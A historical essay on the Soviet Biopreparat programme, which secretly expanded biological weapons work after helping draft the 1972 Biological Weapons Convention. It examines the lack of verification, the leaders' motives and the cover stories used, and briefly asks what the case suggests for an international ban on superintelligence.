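# Biopreparat: the Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban, and what it suggests about a ban on superintelligence

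## The 1972 ban and the questions its breach raises

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and has been in force since March 1975. The Soviet Union worked out the final text with the United States and became one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. At about the same time, Soviet leaders enlarged the weapons programme that the treaty was about to outlaw. Milton Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decision to the very end of 1971, after the UN General Assembly had commended the Convention on 16 December. He writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev then approved what he calls a massive expansion. Under American pressure, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted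 in 1992 that the offensive work had continued until March of that year.

Biopreparat was a nominally civilian organisation that the Soviet authorities set up in the early 1970s to do much of the research and development for their biological weapons programme. The programme began in 1928, and after 1972 it also included major facilities of the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, 40 to 50 sites in all by Leitenberg's count.

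### What the law left open before 1972

A biological weapon uses living germs to cause disease or death in people, animals or plants. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, cites a 1970 World Health Organization definition under which the agent does its harm by multiplying inside the victim. The Convention covers both these weapons and toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Toxins do not reproduce, so they harm only those they reach directly.

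The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which governments wrote after the gas attacks of the First World War, already prohibited the use of chemical and "bacteriological" methods of warfare. But as Grunden and Tuovinen (2025) point out in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, it did not cover manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring such weapons, and it included no way to check compliance. Richard Nixon, the American president from 1969, described it as a ban on first use. On that reading, a government could legally stockpile germ weapons and declare that it held them for retaliation. The United States had proposed the Protocol but did not ratify it for half a century. President Gerald Ford signed the ratification on 22 January 1975 (U.S. Department of State, *Editorial Note*).

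### From the British draft to the signing

Diplomats had long treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, and this held up agreement on either. On 10 July 1969, Britain submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union and its allies replied in September with a draft that covered both kinds. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, an official negotiating history, the Soviet representative argued that the 1925 Protocol had treated the two together and that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States answered that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and that many states kept stocks to deter their use and would not disarm without reliable assurance that their rivals were doing the same. It thought biological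 weapons would be easier to address and saw no reason to delay a treaty on them until chemical weapons were settled.

The Nixon administration was meanwhile reviewing its own arsenal. According to summaries in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for the review and then told his staff to drop the abbreviation "CBW" because it combined two separate programmes. Nixon (1969) announced the result on 25 November 1969 in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*. He renounced all use of biological weapons, confined future American work to defensive research such as immunisation, and ordered plans for disposing of existing stocks. His reason was that germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".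 He also endorsed the British draft, which until then only Canada had supported. In February 1970 the White House extended the renunciation to toxins. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972.

None of this required anything of Moscow, and the talks of 1970 produced no agreement. Then, on 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies dropped their opposition and submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1971), Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, passed on the State Department's judgement that the Soviets had moved "from propaganda tactics to serious negotiations". American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a common text by 5 August. The General Assembly endorsed it by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international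 controls inadequate. China took no part in the negotiations, and its representative called the result a "sham" the following year, objecting that it did not cover chemical weapons.

The common text contained less than the British original. Britain had included an article against using biological weapons in any circumstances. The Soviet draft had no such article, and the United States accepted the omission, arguing that a state that may not possess a weapon cannot use it. According to Leitenberg, the American and Soviet negotiators also deleted a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification, in which inspectors visit places where a breach might occur. The final treaty does not ban research, so a laboratory may study a dangerous germ until the work becomes "development", a word the treaty does not define.

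Kissinger's memorandum contradicts Leitenberg on verification. Kissinger told Nixon that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification, and that both relied on complaints followed by investigation under UN auspices. He was describing drafts then under negotiation, so his account probably deserves more weight. Leitenberg may have had the British investigation procedure in mind. If Kissinger was right, the negotiators of 1971 could not have bargained away an inspection system, because neither side had proposed one.

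### Why Washington accepted a treaty without inspections

Kissinger's memorandum also explains the American reasoning. Inspection could work only if it was "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and neither government wanted the other's officials in its laboratories. The weapons had "questionable utility", and Nixon had already given them up, so a treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States already followed. All the agencies concerned therefore judged the complaint procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

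The "hence" in that sentence is justified only if the other premise is also true, that biological weapons were hardly worth having and a cheat would gain little. Otherwise, the best safeguard on offer might still not be good enough. A nuclear power could reasonably believe this premise after reviewing its own programme, but it was a claim about American needs, and the memorandum offers no evidence that Soviet planners shared it. Within the year the Central Committee had acted on the opposite view.

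Nixon also reputedly dismissed the Convention in private. The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13* (1972), an archivists' log of a taped talk between Nixon and Kissinger in the Oval Office on the day of the signing, lists the ceremony among its subjects, along with Vietnam and the president's coming trip to Moscow. It contains no transcript, so it cannot confirm any scornful remark. Kissinger's memorandum is firmer evidence that the White House thought the stakes were low. The Soviet side did care about the ceremony. In a telephone transcript published by the U.S. Department of State, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, presses Kissinger for a decision on whether Nixon would attend.

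### What the Convention requires

In Article I, the treaty's central promise, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins whose type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. Tuzmukhamedov reads "never in any circumstances" as giving up reciprocity, which closes the gap in the 1925 Protocol because a party may not keep an arsenal even to answer an attack in kind.

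Under the article, legality depends on type, quantity and above all purpose. There is no list of forbidden germs, because doctors and vaccine makers need the same organisms as weapons makers. But purpose is hard to inspect. A factory that makes livestock vaccine keeps live cultures of the germ, grows them in large closed vessels, and seals off the work to protect its staff and the neighbourhood. A weapons factory would have much the same features. Unused vessels are weak evidence of a weapons programme, because a prudent manager keeps spare capacity for epidemics, which can multiply demand for vaccine in weeks. An inspector who counted every vessel would still need evidence of what the owners meant to do with them, and a guilty government keeps that evidence, such as orders and war plans, somewhere else.

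Equipment of this kind is dual-use, with both peaceful and military purposes, so its presence alone does not show intent. Inspection can still help, because inspectors can compare a plant's output with its sales, question its staff, and ask why a vaccine maker employs army officers. But they would need wide access, as Kissinger saw.

Article II gave the parties nine months from entry into force to destroy any banned items they held or turn them to peaceful use. The heads of all American federal departments and agencies certified that their organizations were in full compliance as of the deadline, 26 December 1975. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union apparently did not start destroying its stocks until late 1989.

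A government that suspected another of breaching the Convention had two remedies. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. If that fails, Article VI allows a complaint to the UN Security Council, which may then open an investigation, and the parties promise to cooperate with it. The complaint should include "all possible evidence", but the Convention gives the complainant no right to enter the suspect's territory to collect it. Compliance with other arms agreements of the period was easier to check. Tuzmukhamedov contrasts the Convention with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relied on International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, and with the Soviet-American agreements on strategic nuclear weapons, which each side could monitor from outside the other's borders with satellites and radar.

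The Security Council was also poorly suited to handling complaints under this treaty. The Convention's three depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, were all permanent members of the Council, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed an inquiry into a complaint against it. Their vetoes did not come from being depositaries, a largely clerical role that involves receiving the documents by which states join and telling the other parties about them. Tuzmukhamedov explains that treaties of the time had three depositaries in order to draw in states that some governments did not recognise. But under Article XIV, the Convention could enter into force only after 22 governments, including all three depositaries, had ratified it. The Soviet leadership could therefore have kept the ban from binding anyone by not ratifying it, but it chose to ratify.

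The Soviet Union could also have withdrawn from the convention. Article XIII allows a party to leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are. Such a notice would have alerted every other government to a possible Soviet weapons program. Moscow stayed in and committed a secret breach, which means secretly breaking a rule while publicly endorsing it.

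### Timeline

The treaty dates below follow the State Department's history, and those for the Soviet programme follow Leitenberg.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June 1925 | Governments sign the Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and biological weapons |
| 1928 | The Soviet programme begins |
| 25 November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons and backs the British draft |
| 30 March 1971 | The Soviet Union drops its opposition to a separate biological treaty |
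| 16 December 1971 | The UN General Assembly commends the Convention |
| End of 1971 | The Central Committee approves the expansion of the Soviet programme |
| 10 April 1972 | The Convention opens for signature in Washington, London and Moscow |
| 26 March 1975 | The Convention enters into force |
| October 1989 | The director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defects to Britain |
| 1992 | Yeltsin admits the programme and promises to abolish it |

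### From germs to superintelligence

The Convention's preamble calls the use of germs as weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", words Nixon had used in 1969 about the weapons that the Geneva Protocol covers. This is the language of taboo, a prohibition that rests on a sense of what must not be done, and not only on practical advantage. In his memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger weighed only practical advantages and drawbacks. He considered the weapons of doubtful use and inspection a nuisance, and he saw no drawback to the treaty. The United States kept its promise, so private calculation need not lead to cheating. But a government's public endorsement of a taboo is poor evidence of how it reasons in private, and without verification, the means by which parties check one another's compliance, outsiders have little else to go on.

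A ban on superintelligence, an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would face the same difficulty. If the great powers publicly endorsed a taboo on building such a system, would one of them build it in secret, as the Soviet Union enlarged its germ weapons programme after helping to write the treaty that banned such weapons? How many of the conditions that made the Soviet breach attractive, and possible to hide for so long, would be present again?

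## Why the Soviet leadership signed the ban and expanded the programme

The men who expanded the Soviet programme left no public account of their reasons. Every document from the time on the offensive work remains classified, as Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, and the officers who ran it have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Historians therefore depend on civilian scientists from Biopreparat, some of whom defected while others stayed in Russia and later published memoirs or gave interviews. Even the managers among them were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, which were made by the Politburo, the small committee that headed the Communist Party, and the General Staff, the central planning body of the armed forces. The scientists knew about those decisions only from what military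 colleagues had let slip.

Zilinskas and Leitenberg published a history of the programme in 2012. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, they interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists over about a decade and drew on dozens of other sources, but could not settle why the Soviet Union had wanted the weapons. The Soviet papers that have reached the West include memoranda of January 1990, posted by the National Security Archive, in which the foreign and defence ministries disagree over how much to admit. But the Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 run only from 1986 to 1992, according to Leitenberg, so the earliest dates from about fifteen years after the decision.

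Even the date when the leadership approved the expansion is uncertain. Leitenberg puts it at the very end of 1971. Zilinskas allows any time between 1969 and 1971, and mentions a top secret edict of 1971 that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The orders that set up the Fifteenth Directorate, the part of the General Staff that would run the enlarged programme, date from 1973. These were most likely steps in one process, with two years of argument, approval in 1971 and new offices afterwards. If Leitenberg's date is right, the leaders approved the expansion months after Soviet and American negotiators had agreed on the Convention's text, and knew what it would prohibit.

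### A stagnant programme

By the late 1960s, Zilinskas writes, the older programme was producing no significant advances. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later held a senior post in Biopreparat, told him that the work was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it.

Zilinskas gives two probable reasons. The first is that most top defence ministry officials had come to think nuclear weapons far surpassed biological ones. The second is that Soviet biology was poor. From the 1930s the agronomist Trofim Lysenko used doctored data to persuade Stalin that he could double or triple harvests. Stalin and then Khrushchev gave his theory full state support, and Soviet biologists could no longer teach or practise Mendelian genetics. The government turned against Lysenko's doctrine only after Khrushchev fell in 1964. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes had sheltered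 geneticists under false pretences, but most Soviet microbiologists of the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology, the study of how genes and proteins work.

A top secret Soviet decree of 17 August 1967 fits badly with the story that the programme was in decline. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff describes it in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), in a passage that Zilinskas quotes. The decree reviewed what Soviet leaders took to be an extensive and successful American programme of chemical and biological warfare, and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Garthoff could not obtain the decree and knew of it from a reference in the index to closed Central Committee files. Zilinskas cites it in support of the story of decline, but a government that orders new preparations does not look ready to close its programme down. Perhaps the leaders wanted to match the American arsenal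 and their own scientists had failed to deliver the weapons to do so. Either way, Soviet officials were justifying germ weapons by pointing to American ones two years before Nixon renounced such weapons, when the United States did have a programme.

### Ovchinnikov's proposal

Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who built a political career alongside his scientific one. Born in 1934, he joined the Communist Party at 28, took charge of a protein chemistry laboratory in 1967 and became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970. Nobody rose that far without the approval of Party committees. By the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, and he also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that oversaw weapons development. One of his former graduate students remembered that he had impressed Brezhnev.

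Soviet biologists who followed Western journals could see that they were falling further behind the West. Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov's at the Academy, later recalled two signs of this: a November 1969 paper on isolating a set of bacterial genes, and the news that the US Congress had granted geneticists $10 million from the 1971 budget. Zilinskas supposes that Ovchinnikov saw this too and concluded that he could get money quickly only by promising military benefits.

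The main evidence is a memorandum that no historian has seen. Vladimir Pasechnik, the laboratory director who defected in 1989, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly called the work vital to national defence and asked for long-term state funding like that given to the nuclear programme. He was said to have modelled the memorandum on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for an atomic bomb. Pasechnik had not read it either, but friends at the Academy had told him the gist. In slides for a University of Maryland (2013) presentation of the joint history, Leitenberg dates the scientists' memorandum to 1971 and lists four names, including Ovchinnikov and Baev. He calls their motive "parochial", a competition for resources to do molecular genetics.

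Colleagues also recalled Ovchinnikov saying that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". An American newspaper printed a version in 1984 with vaccines and a virus in place of the drugs and the weapon. Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, and since it circulates in two forms, it may well be folklore. Better evidence of Ovchinnikov's access comes from the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who met him in Moscow in June 1985 and wrote down what he heard. Ovchinnikov told him that he had obtained Brezhnev's personal backing to modernise Soviet biology for medicine and agriculture. He did not mention weapons, but he was unlikely to discuss them with an American.

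In 1971 he was offering mostly a forecast. Genetic engineering means altering an organism by changing its genes or adding genes from another. In 1972, after the date Pasechnik gave for the memorandum, Paul Berg's laboratory in the United States published the first experiments that joined DNA from different sources. The Soviet leadership committed itself to weapons based on a technique that nobody had yet shown to work, on the assurances of scientists who wanted the laboratories.

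### Smirnov and the General Staff

Ovchinnikov needed a customer inside the armed forces. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov was an army doctor who had run the Red Army's medical service in the Second World War and served as Stalin's minister of health. Soon after Stalin's death he took over the Seventh Directorate of the General Staff, which managed germ weapons. He then headed its successor, the Fifteenth Directorate, until he retired in 1985. Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare".

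At the end of the 1960s, some of Smirnov's colleagues saw no need for his programme. They said it was not solving problems, and the growing nuclear arsenal strengthened their case. Nixon's decision probably strengthened it again, since the Americans had judged the same weapons to be of little military use. A new science with frightening possibilities would have given Smirnov an answer to both complaints. He could have said that the old programme had failed because its methods were old, and that the Americans were about to apply better ones.

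Zilinskas infers much of this. He thinks Smirnov would have read a November 1970 article in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, about weapons that might harm some ethnic groups more than others. Soviet officers tended to assume that such an article had official approval, because it would have needed approval in the Soviet Union. He also cites an article in which two retired Soviet generals alleged that the Pentagon had long funded work on "genetic weapons". That article appeared in 1977, so it cannot have influenced anyone in 1971, and at most it records what Soviet officers had been telling one another.

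Zilinskas and his co-author on the joint history disagree slightly about the rest of the defence ministry. Zilinskas believes there was probably no opposition in the General Staff to acquiring new weapons through biotechnology. His co-author's University of Maryland slides describe the ministry as "not enthused" with the decision and say it partly carried on with the older methods. The slides seem more plausible, given what both authors report about the doubters of the late 1960s. A ministry that had asked for the new programme would have adopted its methods more quickly.

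### How the decision passed through the Politburo

Brezhnev disliked thinking about war. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev left military decisions to the defence minister and let him define what forces the country needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at an Academy institute, similarly said that the Politburo delegated weapons procurement to the ministry, that the General Staff defined the threat, and that no politician seriously challenged either.

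Zilinskas concludes from this that the Politburo left the choice about germ weapons to the General Staff. Brezhnev would have let it be known that he favoured modern biotechnology, and officials would have understood that "there is an opinion", a Soviet phrase for a wish from above that nobody questioned. The military would then have decided what the wish meant for weapons. This argument relies on an analogy with nuclear weapons, because the interviews with Danilevich and Tsygichko dealt almost entirely with nuclear forces. Zilinskas points out that the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two volumes of results.

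Secrecy further reduced the number of people involved. Zilinskas thinks that only a few people even on the General Staff knew of the existing programme or the plan to enlarge it, because the work was about to become illegal and so carried a higher classification than nuclear weapons. He also thinks the Military-Industrial Commission had no part in the original decision, although it later became crucial to the programme. Leitenberg states in his slides that it must have had a role, through its links to Ovchinnikov. Neither has a document that settles the question. On both accounts, very few people could have objected that the plan contradicted what the Soviet Union was about to promise the world.

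### Did Moscow disbelieve the American renunciation?

Soviet officials had some grounds for doubting Nixon. The US Army later told Congress that its germ programme had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 firms before 1969. An officer who knew of these links could easily imagine the Pentagon closing its own laboratories and moving the work to universities and companies. According to Zilinskas, Smirnov probably argued this. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation through former American weapons laboratories that the US government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

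All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended routine, compulsory briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. Its officers told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some listeners found this a crude appeal to patriotism. The officers never presented any evidence, according to the University of Maryland slides.

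This suspicion does little to explain the decision. The interviewees mostly worked in the civilian institutes that the decision created, so what they heard shows how the state motivated its staff afterwards. Petrovsky's visit also came too late to influence the decision. Zilinskas has no doubt that the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, saw raw reports showing that the Americans had given up their programme, but they may not have passed these on. The GRU often gave the General Staff inflated figures on American forces, which helped generals and arms manufacturers obtain money. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never located an American offensive site between 1971 and 1992. That failure did not lead anyone to close the Soviet programme, so the suspicion cannot have kept it going, though it may well have been sincere among people who saw only the briefings.

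### The false reports from American double agents

American intelligence fed the suspicion. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army used double agents, whom Moscow took for its own spies, to try to mislead Soviet scientists about American chemical and biological research. According to the University of Maryland slides, one was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer whom the Americans had recruited. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, the operators added the false claim that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive germ weapons programme.

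They had not told the CIA or the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. In 1971 the FBI briefed a group at the State Department, a participant alerted the Council, and the deception stopped by the middle of the year. Leitenberg could not establish how it ended, or whether the agents sent Moscow a closing message. If they sent none, their last reports would have stood uncorrected.

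The effect of the American deception is disputed, and Leitenberg's own accounts differ. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the joint history of 2012 calls the operation "a horrendous mistake" and says it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger claim from the same book, that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff and foreign ministry officials, and with senior scientists in the programme. The slides add that no informant had heard of the American reports, and that no version of the scientists' memorandum or the Central Committee's decision mentions them.

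Garthoff takes the possibility of harm more seriously, and asks in the subtitle of his article whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". In *Cold War Stories*, Ramsay cites a newsletter's account of a 2001 Princeton conference at which Garthoff mentioned a related operation, run through an American sergeant named Cassidy. Garthoff reportedly said that it may have spurred the Soviets to make deadlier chemical and biological agents, but this is hearsay, relayed first by the newsletter and then by Ramsay. According to the newsletter, the deception may also have led Moscow to think Washington was violating the Convention. That claim should be treated with care, because the operators had stopped before the Convention existed.

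Leitenberg's conclusion is stronger than his evidence supports. The Central Committee papers he could read begin in 1986, and his informants on the scientific side had no access to reports from spies, so neither source would be expected to mention the reports even if they had mattered. The timing also suggests some influence, since the false claims arrived between late 1969 and mid-1971, when Smirnov needed an American threat to point to. But by then the Soviet Union had run a germ weapons programme for four decades, and the decree of 1967 had already called for a response to the Americans. The deception may have helped Smirnov win an argument, but Soviet leaders would probably have had the same ambition without it.

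### Fear of falling behind, and the people who gained from it

Soviet military planners feared American technology. Officers and analysts who spoke to American interviewers in the early 1990s said the Soviet Union developed new weapons mainly in reaction to American ones. The General Staff believed that the balance of power around 1970 heavily favoured the United States, and it also worried about China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Several of the former weapons scientists thought that China, with its huge population, was the intended target.

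This fear explains the interest in genetic engineering better than it explains the breach. A government that feared American biology could have built laboratories, trained geneticists and studied the threat within the Convention, without making weapons. The Soviet government did part of this openly, issuing an edict in 1974 on biotechnology for medicine, agriculture and industry. There must have been another reason for the offensive work.

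Lobbying explains much of that gap. Ovchinnikov may have offered weapons because he could get money for molecular biology no other way. Several interviewees said that he had no personal interest in germ warfare and valued the programme for the power and patronage it gave him. Smirnov, by contrast, wanted the weapons themselves. The former scientists nearly all agree that Ovchinnikov was the decisive persuader, and their accounts are the most direct testimony available on any of the explanations.

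This account has a bias, however. The witnesses were scientists, who could watch an academician at work but not what happened inside the General Staff. Ovchinnikov died in 1988, before any of them spoke to Western researchers, which made him a convenient person to blame for a programme in which they had made their own careers. Lobbying is also only part of the explanation, because Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could give the leaders reasons to want the weapons, but the leaders had to be open to persuasion and willing to sign a treaty banning those weapons at the same time.

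### A treaty that promised prestige at little risk

The Soviet government presented itself as a country that only defended against germ weapons, and it could support that image by signing a treaty that it had helped to write and whose records it would help to keep. The Kremlin had guarded the image for decades. When Marshal Kliment Voroshilov declared in 1938 that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against an aggressor who used them first, civilian leaders considered the remark a gross indiscretion. From 1949 onwards, the government also falsely accused the United States of using germ weapons, most famously in Korea.

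Signing the ban also suited Brezhnev's policy of détente, the easing of tension with Washington that led to the summit of May 1972. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971, "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while." He reportedly added that the Soviet Union needed Western credit and technology, and would continue its military programmes until it could take a harder line in the 1980s. Zilinskas suggests that a larger biological weapons programme would have helped Brezhnev answer critics of détente at home. The quotation comes from a later American account and does not mention biological weapons. If it is accurate, though, Brezhnev saw no contradiction between signing agreements and continuing to build up arms.

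The best-known witness for the cynical reading is Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected to the United States and published a memoir in 1985. Leitenberg's slides present the idea that the end of the American programme offered a chance of unilateral advantage, and cite Shevchenko on the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the defence ministry. The slides sum up the matter as "pure cynical deception". Shevchenko's testimony has some independent value because he was a diplomat and not a scientist from the weapons institutes. But like the scientists, he was recalling events years later, after changing sides.

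Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including a high probability of keeping the work secret. With no inspectors to check, the Soviet Union risked almost nothing by falsely stating, when it ratified the Convention in 1975, that it did not possess any biological weapons. Secrecy did make the weapons less valuable, because a government cannot deter an enemy with an arsenal it denies having. Their military value lay in surprise or actual use, and even that was doubtful. According to Leitenberg, the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and he and Zilinskas never found out in what circumstances the General Staff meant to use the weapons.

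The evidence suggests that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov proposed the expansion, and that the leaders accepted it because the treaty gave them so little reason to refuse. Suspicion of the Americans made acceptance easier. The old programme might have declined on its own without the lobbying. If the leaders had expected inspections, someone in the Politburo would have had to ask what would happen if inspectors found the programme.

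### The breach condition

A simple inequality shows why the missing inspectors mattered so much. A state that weighs only costs and benefits will cheat if

G > p × C

where G is the gain it expects from cheating, p is the chance that others catch it, and C is the cost of being caught. This rule of thumb is the breach condition. It illustrates the incentives and does not record Soviet reasoning: nobody has found a paper in which a Soviet official made such a calculation.

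Suppose a state caught breaking a treaty would lose 100 units of whatever it values, such as trade, reputation and its rivals' goodwill. If inspectors would catch it half the time, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 50 units. If the chance of being caught is 2 in 100, any gain above 2 units is enough, even though the loss from exposure is the same. The choice must have looked roughly like this second case to Soviet leaders in 1971. The lack of inspections and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept down both the chance of being caught and the loss that would follow, so a programme of uncertain military value could still seem worthwhile.

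A state can also underrate its risk by looking only a year or two ahead. If the chance of exposure is 2 in 100 each year, the chance of at least one exposure over n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Over eighteen years, which is how long Moscow cheated successfully according to Leitenberg's slides, this comes to about 30 in 100, and the gain needed to justify cheating rises from 2 units to about 30. Leaders who looked only a year or two ahead would have judged cheating worthwhile each year, because they would not have counted the risks they had already run.

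The four explanations change different parts of the inequality. Belief in a hidden American programme raises G, because abstaining would leave the Soviet Union defenceless against a rival that cheats. It may lower C, because a Soviet government accused of cheating could accuse the Americans in return. Fear of American genetics also raises G. A treaty without inspectors lowers p. If the Americans really have disarmed, G rises because no American arsenal would match a secret Soviet one.

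Lobbying is harder to fit into the inequality, which assumes that a single decision-maker receives the gain and suffers the consequences of exposure. Ovchinnikov got his laboratories and Smirnov kept his directorate from the first year. Exposure would harm the Soviet Union as a whole and whoever was governing it at the time. That turned out to be Mikhail Gorbachev, who was not yet in the Politburo in 1971. The men who advised the leadership on the size of G therefore had good reason to exaggerate it and little personal reason to worry about p or C.

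## How the programme was hidden, and what secrecy cost it

Because the Soviet Union faced no inspectors, it could avoid exposure as long as foreigners noticed little and its own scientists kept quiet. The enlarged programme was too big to hide inside a few army compounds, so after 1971 the leadership placed much of the new work in institutes and factories that looked civilian, and partly were. This disguise worked well enough until the first major defector left in 1989. It probably also slowed the work, though scholars disagree about how much.

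### The parts of the programme

The Fifteenth Directorate, which headed the programme, had the code name Post Office Box A-1968, because Soviet officials commonly gave secret bodies a postal number instead of a name. According to Zilinskas, Biopreparat reported to the directorate. On paper, however, it belonged to the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian agency under the Council of Ministers.

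Leitenberg lists the main components in his University of Maryland slides:

| Part of the programme | Main sites | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Kirov, Zagorsk, Sverdlovsk, Vozrozhdeniye Island | Research, production and open-air tests |
| Biopreparat | Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Stepnogorsk | Research and development, with production at Stepnogorsk |
| Agriculture ministry | Vladimir, Pokrov, Golitsino, Otar, Tashkent | Weapons against livestock and crops |
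| Health ministry | The anti-plague institutes | Supporting research |
| Academy of Sciences | Four institutes | Supporting research |

The three military institutes were older than the Convention. The army moved one to Kirov during the Second World War, and in the following decade it added one at Zagorsk for work on viruses and one at Sverdlovsk for production. Biopreparat's institutes were meant to bring in the genetics that the military ones lacked. The Academy's part is the only one that a Russian institute director has described with some pride. In a 2013 interview that Zilinskas quotes, the head of Ovchinnikov's old institute said that five Academy institutes, including his own, had worked on what he called "biosecurity" under secret decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985.

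The programme also depended on mobilisation plants, which were civilian factories kept ready to make weapons material if war approached. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving the order. The Soviet government approved the first, at Berdsk and Omutninsk, in 1957 and 1958, when no treaty banned making germ weapons. Giving the plants civilian work probably served at first to save money, since a factory that sells something in peacetime costs less than one that stands idle. After the ban took effect in 1975, it also helped with secrecy, because a mobilisation plant in peacetime might contain no weapons for a visitor to find.

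Estimates of the number of sites differ. Leitenberg's figure of 40 to 50 covers all the ministries. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives five military facilities and nearly 50 others under civilian cover, while the University of Maryland slides give Biopreparat alone five main institutes and 40 further facilities. Biopreparat also owned design offices and ordinary drug factories, so the most likely reason for the difference is that some writers count everything it owned and others count only the places that did weapons work.

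### Founding dates and staff numbers

Sources give at least three founding dates for Biopreparat. Zilinskas writes that the top secret edict of 1971 ordered its creation. The Federation of American Scientists dates it to a 1973 decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. Other accounts date it to an order issued by the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry on 24 April 1974. These dates are compatible, since the leadership decided in 1971, the government issued its decree in 1973, and a civilian agency took formal ownership in 1974. By the time of the 1973 decree, the government had set up a council on molecular biology and genetics, whose members included the defence ministry, the Academy, and the health and agriculture ministries. Biopreparat was to carry out the council's programme. It received the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk two months after the 1974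 order.

Staff estimates also depend on who is included. The usual figure for Biopreparat, 30,000 to 40,000 people, covers everyone on the payroll, including workers who made antibiotics or laboratory instruments. Estimates for the whole Soviet programme are higher because they add the staff of the military institutes and the other ministries. FAS puts the number of scientists expert in deadly pathogens much lower, at 1,000 to 2,000.

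Fewer still had official permission to know what the work was for. At Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Koltsovo, 30 of the 4,200 staff (about 0.7 per cent) held the top clearance, according to the University of Maryland slides. If the share was the same throughout Biopreparat, only 200 to 300 employees were cleared to know the full truth. This is a rough estimate, because the share must have varied between sites.

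### The cover stories

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and Biopreparat's was easy to believe. The country already had a large industry that grew microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. An organisation that claimed to be modernising this industry had a plausible reason to need large closed vessels and people who could handle dangerous cultures. According to the slides, about 15 per cent of an institute's work was civilian, and it was done as cover, so that managers had something true to tell the local population. The civilian work later became important in its own right. By 1988 Biopreparat controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics, so a foreigner who suspected it of making weapons would have found that it really did supply hospitals.

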